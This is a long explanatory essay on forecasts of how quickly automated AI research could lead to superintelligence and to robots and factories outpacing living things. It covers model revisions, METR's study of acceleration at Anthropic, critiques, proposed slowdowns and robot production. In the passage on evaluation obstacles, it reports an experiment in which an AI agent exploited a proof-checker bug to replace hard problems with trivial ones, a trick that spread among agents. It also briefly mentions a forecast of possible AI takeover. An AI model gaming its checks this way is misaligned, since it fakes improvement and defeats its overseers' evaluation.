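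Raising the automated share $f$ from zero to 99% multiplies effective labour by 100, but within Kwa's range for $\alpha$ it makes software progress only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Most of the acceleration has to come from more chips. Even so, research output in most of his simulations is 300 to 3,000 times greater by 2035.

Kwa deliberately made the model cautious. It treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it cannot represent the stage in which superhuman taste speeds up research further. He wrote that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if such taste makes research far more efficient. Because the model forecasts dates rather than the length of takeoff, its results don't test how long the interval lasts. They do make its start more credible, since his much simpler method gives a similar date.

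The two models also differ in how well labour and computing power can replace each other, which the formula for bottlenecks measures with $\rho$. The AI Futures Project's median for $\rho$ is −0.15. If labour and computing power had equal weights, that would limit the gain from unlimited labour to a factor of about 100. Kwa used zero, which removes the limit. Lifland objected that zero also implies infinite progress from infinite computing power, even with no extra researchers. Kwa did not find this so implausible, and guessed that people with infinite computing power could build ASI in days to weeks. He also found that the choice of $\rho$ hardly affects the dates, because the ratio of labour to chips changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period.

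His criticism of the time horizon applies mainly to the starting date. For takeoff, the most important input is how quickly AI's research taste improves, which Kokotajlo set at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. In a 2026 reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project, Lifland reported that using his value in Kokotajlo's version lengthened the time from an AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. That effect is much smaller than 21 years, but it reflects only the disagreement between two colleagues, and the true value could lie well outside their range.

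### Google DeepMind's report gives no interval

The June 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues does not estimate the time from AGI to ASI. They write that reliable forecasts of how quickly AI will improve are not possible today. Because growth might be exponential or faster, small uncertainties about its rate soon lead to enormous uncertainty in the forecast, and a median estimate may be of little use for making decisions.

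They don't estimate the time from AGI to ASI, but their estimate would be longer than the AI Futures Project's because they define AGI less strictly and ASI more strictly. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time.

| Route | How it could lead to ASI | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power | How much ability each increase adds |
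| New methods | A fundamentally different way of building AI | When anyone will find one |
| Collectives | Many AGIs working together, like a company or a market | Which tasks groups do better than individuals |
| Recursive improvement | AI improving its own code, training data and division of labour | Whether the gains accelerate or die out |

Of these routes, only scaling has a track record to extrapolate from. Recursive improvement, which the last stage of the AI Futures Model covers, has no precedent. Genewein and colleagues still want researchers to build such models, preferably many different ones, and keep revising them.

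They give an illustration rather than an estimate of the interval. In it, individual AIs stop improving at human level, only 1,000 copies can run at first, and effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. After one year there could be 10,000 copies, and after five years 100 million, or a million running a hundred times faster. They ask whether this would amount to ASI after five years, and if not, after 10 or 15.

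Their definition of ASI allows a rough estimate. ASI must outperform tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time, which by headcount alone requires a few hundred thousand copies working at human speed. If the number of copies starts at 1,000 and grows tenfold a year, it reaches that level in two to three years. But their definition of AGI only requires each copy to match a median person, and no one knows whether enough median people can do the work of experts.

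Genewein and colleagues also list obstacles, without estimating how many years each would add. They think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor one. Chip progress since the 1970s has needed an 18-fold increase in the number of researchers. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers would increase that much in little more than a year, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

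Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, proposes a more serious obstacle. His "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not discover fundamentally new ones. The report suggests that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, AI would have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world, and its intelligence could grow only as fast as experimental science. The example is weaker than it seems, because no person of that era could have arrived at general relativity either. It took a whole society several generations, and the report notes that collectives of AIs might still reach superintelligence.

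Another obstacle is evaluation. AI that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and people can't provide one quickly enough once AI has surpassed them. The report describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents protested. With feedback like that, an AI could appear to improve itself without getting any better. Neither the AI Futures Model nor METR's model includes this problem as a separate factor.

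Other possible obstacles are a shortage of training data, the cost of further scaling, the limits of current training methods, and deliberate slowdowns. Genewein and colleagues think that regulation or a public backlash could delay ASI even if it remained technically possible, but that economic and military competition might override both.

### April 2026: an earlier start

The AI Futures Project's own dates began to move back before that report appeared. Kokotajlo published the first quarterly revision on 2 April.

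| Median date for an AC | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success horizon he required of an AC from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

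Both men's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The whole sequence shifted, but the expected time between milestones hardly changed. Minor adjustments made the takeoff Kokotajlo forecast slightly faster. None of the main reasons for the revision concerned research taste or the pace of progress after full automation.

Lifland and Kokotajlo still disagreed widely about the required horizon, which Lifland put at 125 years of human work and Kokotajlo at one year. Yet putting Lifland's figure into Kokotajlo's version delayed the AC by only 14 months, because the horizon grows faster and faster in the model. This partly answers Kwa's criticism, since the required horizon makes little difference if growth accelerates, but the AC's date still depends heavily on whether it does.

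The definition of an AC also drew criticism. By then the project described it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader objected that no company will ever face that choice, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether AI had reached the milestone. The reply conceded the weakness but said all the alternatives considered had seemed worse. Any interval measured from an AC has an uncertain starting point for this reason.

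### August 2026: new evidence for the same dates

On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published the AI Futures Project's next revision. The dates became only slightly earlier, but the revision added two ways to estimate them. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trusted most, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Kwa had recommended this kind of measure in February.

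An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives:

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That gives the spring of 2028. The weakest input is the current uplift. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the average answer had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives the spring of 2030.

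Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and the time horizon all gave him nearly the same date. A comparison with *AI 2027* gave a similar one, since an AC would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028 at 60 to 75% of that scenario's pace. The agreement is reassuring but limited evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three extrapolations himself. The forecasters said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have been unconsciously biased.

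The August revision also changed the takeoff estimate, in both directions. Very fast takeoffs became less likely because the model now included the time needed to train a new AI before a better algorithm can be of use. Davidson had already allowed for this delay in his own work. The forecasters admitted that they had overlooked it until recently and might have missed similar delays.

However, Lifland raised his figure for how quickly research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised his estimate of how many times more valuable a top researcher's taste is than a median researcher's, from 3.7 to 4. He made both changes after seeing results from an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. Kokotajlo kept his figures the same because his value for the pace of improvement was already higher.

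Halstead accounted for the missing hardware effects more bluntly, by limiting the time from an AC to TED-AI. He gave each simulation an equal chance of having no limit, or a limit of ten, five or two years, because he thought AI's help with chips would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely. To allow for unknown delays, he also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

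## November and December 2026: a measured speed-up and the revisions it caused

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts still depended on how much AI was already speeding up AI research, which was poorly known. Anthropic's staff reported large gains, METR's measurements had found small ones, and outsiders relied mainly on what AI companies chose to publish. On 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Within two weeks, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Others argued that AI had caused much less of the speed-up than METR thought, or that the study had little bearing on superintelligence.

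### What METR saw and measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

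The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. According to PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, Anthropic's best models gained 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

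The interval covers only statistical noise. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be "around twice", and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

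The results for unreleased internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared and no change in the rate otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one can argue this from public models alone.

METR also guessed that AI itself caused most of the current speed-up, "perhaps" 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

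Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material, so the study is best read as testimony from well-placed outsiders. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which suggests that full publication would not have settled the matter. PyTorchKR also reports that the agreement between METR and Anthropic had included a check on how the company allocates its computing power, which Anthropic dropped partway through.

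Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it had told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. Two is also the threshold for a dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then.

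### From a doubling to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7

The AI Futures Project published its response on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that METR's findings imply that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. Of the 14 extra index points a year, 80% is about 11, so AI raises the rate from 15 to about 26:

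$$\frac{15 + 0.8 \times 14}{15} \approx 1.75$$

Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one. The new figure was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although Todd said events in general had been moving more slowly than in the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

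Such a surprising result could mean that the forecasts were wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both were partly wrong. If the true overall figure is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.24, which Greenblatt would have predicted. If the overall figure is 3, the AI-driven speed-up is 2.6.

Speeding up all AI progress by 1.7 is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress:

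- **Software has to more than double its pace.** If training compute, the other source of progress, keeps to its old trend, software has to make up the whole difference. Cotra puts the necessary software speed-up at about 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration.
- **Researchers have to speed up more than software does.** Software progress also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
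- **Ideas get harder to find faster.** After months of quicker progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10.

A factor of 10 here means that each researcher gets ten working days for every day that passes in the outside world. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less. In October, Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, which is close to Cotra's figure. She considers the number very uncertain.

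### New dates for a superhuman AI researcher

All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody substantially slows AI development on purpose. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a SAR before 2029. They now define the arrival of a SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather have only its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

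They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration; the later date allows for uncertain inputs |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, but growth may be faster than exponential |
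| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each index point | December 2027, or July 2027 | The earlier date assumes no meaningful automation a year before |
| Tom Davidson's "toy model" | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software intelligence explosion, with superintelligence in about a year |
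| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | Depends on unusual simulations |
| The same, but also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 | Growth since May is slower than in most of the simulations above |

Most of the dates fall within about a year of one another. But as in August, the methods are not independent, because the same team chose them and most of the inputs describe a single company. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is still informative because it does not assume an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its recent pace and research taste keeps improving with it, a SAR arrives in 2027.

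The February date deserves less trust because the forecasters left the model unchanged and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 simulations were fast enough, so the ones they kept have extreme inputs. In the median simulation they kept, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the speed-up came from something the model leaves out, filtering cannot reveal it and only keeps simulations whose existing inputs produce the same result. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for their model's error without reaching a firm conclusion.

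No model had reached the milestone by the autumn. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In observations dated 23 September, METR judged the model substantially more capable than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

On 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, used a different end point, a SAR, and put the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thought the shift towards earlier dates was broadly right but worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the revisions should have come months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying similar things about their own pace.

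Mowshowitz reports two further revisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had defended slow takeoff in 2018, told Patel that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months. A takeover might come before superintelligence or never happen, so Christiano and Patel are not forecasting the same event. Cotra's headline, that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, depends on each gain in research speed bringing the next one sooner.

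### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The speed-up supports a short interval only if AI caused it. After METR's study appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's models had started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. They did so by about the same factor and have since improved along a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's had. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later.

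Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed them to reasoning models. The explanation would also account for the drop in METR's estimate to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If it is right, the speed-up is a single step, and Anthropic should keep gaining about 29 points a year. If AI's help is the main cause and keeps growing, the annual gain should rise well above 29 points during 2027.

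METR partly agrees about late 2025, because it thinks factors other than AI contributed more then than they do now. Its claim is about why progress is still fast a year later, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that claim. People who have only the public data therefore can't rule out Nostalgebraist's explanation.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli offers another candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the latter has very probably grown faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model of Greenblatt's, software progress is proportional to

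$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments. According to Tadepalli, the model implies that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 31% of a doubling. If it is separate from the 20% that METR already assigns to other causes, AI's direct share falls to about half. In a follow-up on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. That would lower the AI Futures Project's figure from 1.7 to less than 1.5.

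This is a serious objection, and the check on computing power that Anthropic cancelled might have helped to settle it. But by Tadepalli's account, AI is the reason for moving the chips, so one could count their effect as part of the feedback. The distinction matters more for the future than for the past, because a company can shift chips from other uses into research only until it runs out of them. After that, its compute for experiments can grow no faster than its total compute.

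Tadepalli's other main target is the speed-up that staff report. He had earlier shown that making researchers seven times as fast would be enough to explain most of METR's result, but now finds that figure incredible. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold gain in labour is worth as much as

$$7^{0.55/0.45} \approx 10.8$$

times the computing power. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers.

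OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. They estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of the year-old GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3, but an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12. He expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

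The trade-off question is better than asking people how many times faster they feel, since people can easily mistake a good day with an AI assistant for a typical one. METR treats the Slack polls as very loose evidence. But the two sets of answers come from different companies and use different baselines. OpenAI's question compared new models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out whatever researchers had gained by the time that model appeared.

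Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest models have caught up with its rivals' public ones, although its reported automation of research looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. If AI's help with research decided who leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models.

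### An earlier start does not settle the length of the interval

METR's study is much more informative about when AI will automate AI research than about what will happen afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, published on 12 November, Tom Davidson (2026) revised his view strongly towards early automation, because AI was both better at research than he had realised and improving faster. He revised his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence. He divided the feedback loop into three links.

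**More capable AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the capability index seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour.

**More labour produces more research.** The limited supply of chips for experiments could weaken this link. Davidson argues that progress has already doubled through extra labour alone, which rules out the most severe bottlenecks that some economists have proposed. His argument assumes that computing power has not grown faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes. Even if Davidson is right, milder bottlenecks might appear later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only with larger training runs.

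The formula for bottlenecks that Davidson discussed in 2025 shows how little the present speed-up says about later limits. In it, a more negative $\rho$ means that labour can replace computing power less easily. With computing power fixed, software progress speeds up as follows:

| $\rho$ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
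| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Cotra estimated that labour had sped up about tenfold and software progress two to three times. Both numbers are uncertain enough that all three rows roughly fit them, but the rows lead to very different takeoffs. In the top row, research has already achieved more than half of the speed-up it can ever get from labour, while in the bottom row nearly all of it is still to come.

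**More research produces more capable AI.** Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than he had believed, because part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater effort. This also partly answers sceptics who accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI labour contributed much. If AI labour explains less of the speed-up, the returns on research explain more, and high returns also make an intelligence explosion more likely. The answer works less well against Tadepalli, who credits the use of more chips.

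Davidson concludes that the outcome "could go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is. Even without one, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

The AI Futures Project expects the step from a SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, to be quick. Its members give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose one of them gives a SAR a 70% chance by then and TED-AI 50%. If TED-AI comes only after a SAR, then in about 71% of the cases where a SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI arrives the same year, so the step must usually take months.

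Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's study contains no evidence about this step. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that automated researchers could quickly master other fields, because that requires data from those fields, which may be slow to collect. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so any sign of faster research moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier. Tadepalli has not decided how serious the data problem is, but is right that the study should not change the mind of anyone who considers that problem decisive.

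Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raised a related doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the AI Futures Project's revision. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. METR's headline result covers only well-specified tasks, so if the chasm is real, the measured doubling overstates progress in the kinds of work that separate a SAR from TED-AI.

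Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, that a company with a SAR could use it to build better AI and would soon have TED-AI or superintelligence. He gives little argument for this. In its favour, AI research is itself partly open-ended, so a machine that chooses research directions better than any person has already overcome some of the difficulty that Kapoor and colleagues describe. But AI experiments give results in hours or weeks, while it may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a medical treatment works.

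None of these arguments provides a measurement of the first interval, from TED-AI to superintelligence. Stronger feedback would shorten that interval and bottlenecks would lengthen it, but an earlier SAR alone would not change its length.

### Deliberate delay

The AI Futures Project's new dates assume no deliberate slowdown, and that assumption became less safe during the autumn. On 12 September, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the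 main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

The AI Futures Project estimated in December that this training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is much shorter than the delay itself because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, so it can start the delayed run with better methods, and because its competitors have not stopped.

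Amodei's proposed wait would affect the interval differently, because it would apply again to each much stronger model. Suppose getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes five training runs, the first lasting two months and each later one 75% as long as the one before. The runs take about six months in total. Four waits of 60 to 90 days add eight to 12 months, which makes the whole process more than twice as long. The waits would probably add less in practice, since researchers could keep using the previous model during each one.

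In an intelligence explosion, most generations of AI would arrive in the final weeks. A required wait of at least 60 days between generations would limit them to about six a year, however fast the research became. The delay would therefore lengthen a fast takeoff by a large factor but a slow one very little. This would work only if the law covered every leading developer and companies could not avoid it by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

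## 2025 to 2026: from superhuman thinking to machines that surpass living things

Most forecasts of superintelligence stop when AI out-thinks people, so they don't cover the second interval, from then until machines surpass living things. Since 2025 a few researchers have estimated parts of that interval, mostly by working out how fast robots and factories could multiply.

### Machines and organisms, measure by measure

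Machines passed organisms long ago on some measures and are far behind on others.

| Measure | Living things | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Power used for thinking | About 20 watts for a human brain | Up to 700 watts for one AI chip of similar estimated speed |
| Capturing sunlight | Most plants store about 1% | Commercial solar panels convert more than 20% |
| Strength and precision | A human arm | Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise for over 50 years |
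| Dexterity and touch | About 17,000 touch receptors in a hand | Roughly 50 actuators (small motors) in each hand of Tesla's Optimus robot, but a much poorer sense of touch |
| Working life | Decades, with self-repair | Perhaps a few days between repairs for a prototype humanoid |
| Time for a population to double | Hours for some bacteria, days for fruit flies, six weeks for rats | Six years for the world's robots, with people building them |

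The doubling times come from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The figure for Tesla's robot is from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI.

The chip in the first row is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, the figure Eth and Davidson used for the brain, but uses 35 times as much power as the brain. If the brain performs $10^{14}$ operations per second, as Moravec thought, the chip uses 3.5 times as much power for the same work. With Bostrom's upper figure of $10^{17}$, it uses 3,500 times as much. Newer chips do more per watt, but a superintelligence would not have to match the brain's efficiency, because a data centre can draw more power. Energy efficiency could therefore be one of the last ways in which machines surpass living things.

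Different machines might pass different tests, just as no organism is best at everything. Bacteria can double in hours, much faster than elephants breed, but they cannot lift what an elephant can.

### Could AI keep itself going without people?

Self-sufficient AI would need machines that work, repair one another and multiply without human labour, so a forecast of it covers several of these measures at once. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such AI might exist within five years, and she thinks it more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both counted from 2026, and neither estimated how long after superintelligence self-sufficient AI would arrive.

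Lee has reported on robots for years and has seen them spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose box-shaped robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still are far from everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repair costs and thin profits held the business back, and he doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

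Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If that is right, the wait for useful robots could be short, since a better AI model could run on robots that already exist. If the main problem is their bodies, companies have to design better ones and then build them in large numbers.

The hand is the main evidence that robots are held back by their bodies. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose essay came up in the debate, argues that engineers don't have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data they need to train a robot.

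Damon Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is less worried. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material through remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. Crude hands can therefore do a good deal of skilled work if their controller is competent. Factories designed for robots could also mount tools directly on mechanical arms, without handles.

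Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. So hands probably won't prevent AI from doing most physical work. But a robot that needs bigger knobs has not surpassed the human hand, so under the strict definition the second interval would not have ended.

The robotic skills that Metaculus users expect around 2030 concern what a robot can do, not how long it lasts. The same is true of the dishwasher-loading robots in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios for that year.

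Repair is harder to work around. With steady production, the number of working robots equals yearly output multiplied by average working life in years. At a hundred million robots a year, a ten-year life gives a billion working robots, while a one-week life gives fewer than two million.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the job of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that wore out after a week would have earned about $5,000. Robots can therefore spread without being as durable as human bodies, but they have to last months rather than days, or be cheap to fix.

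Lee's other objection is about tacit knowledge, the know-how nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs.

Cotra answered that companies will train AI on that knowledge, because chips are in such demand that automating their production would be profitable. She also expected AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee was unsure about the first answer, since machines probably do most of the routine work in a chip factory already. The second seems stronger, particularly once AI is superintelligent, though each failed trial would take two to three months, the time needed to make a batch of advanced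 chips.

They also disagree about how the last human jobs will disappear. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of a task, with a person nearby to carry parts, unload trucks and fix breakdowns. He would take rapid growth in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would look at how many people the whole chain of AI production needs, from mines to power stations. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and would like someone to track the number.

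Automating the last few percent of tasks matters much more for self-sufficiency than for growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. So Lee could be right that AI will depend on people for 50 years, and the physical economy could still grow explosively long before then.

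### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones. One way to judge that range is to count doublings. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes

$$\log_2 \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 13.3 \text{ doublings}$$

| If output doubles every… | The increase takes… |
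|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years |
| 9 months | 10 years |
| 1 year | 13 years |
| 18 months | 20 years |
| 2 years | 27 years |

Lee's range corresponds to a doubling every 9 to 18 months, which is fast for physical goods. According to Denain and Rivière, production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years, and production of wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, doubles about every three and a half. So Lee is not especially pessimistic about manufacturing. Most of his 50 years must come from the wait for a good enough robot and from the last jobs that only people can do.

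Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. If that trend continued, they would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust the extrapolation because it starts from a tiny base and because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

They prefer to ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In the Second World War, American output of fighter planes went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling. But a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West.

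The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which convert a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. The world's entire present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Going from 10 million a year to 100 million a year would take a little over three doublings.

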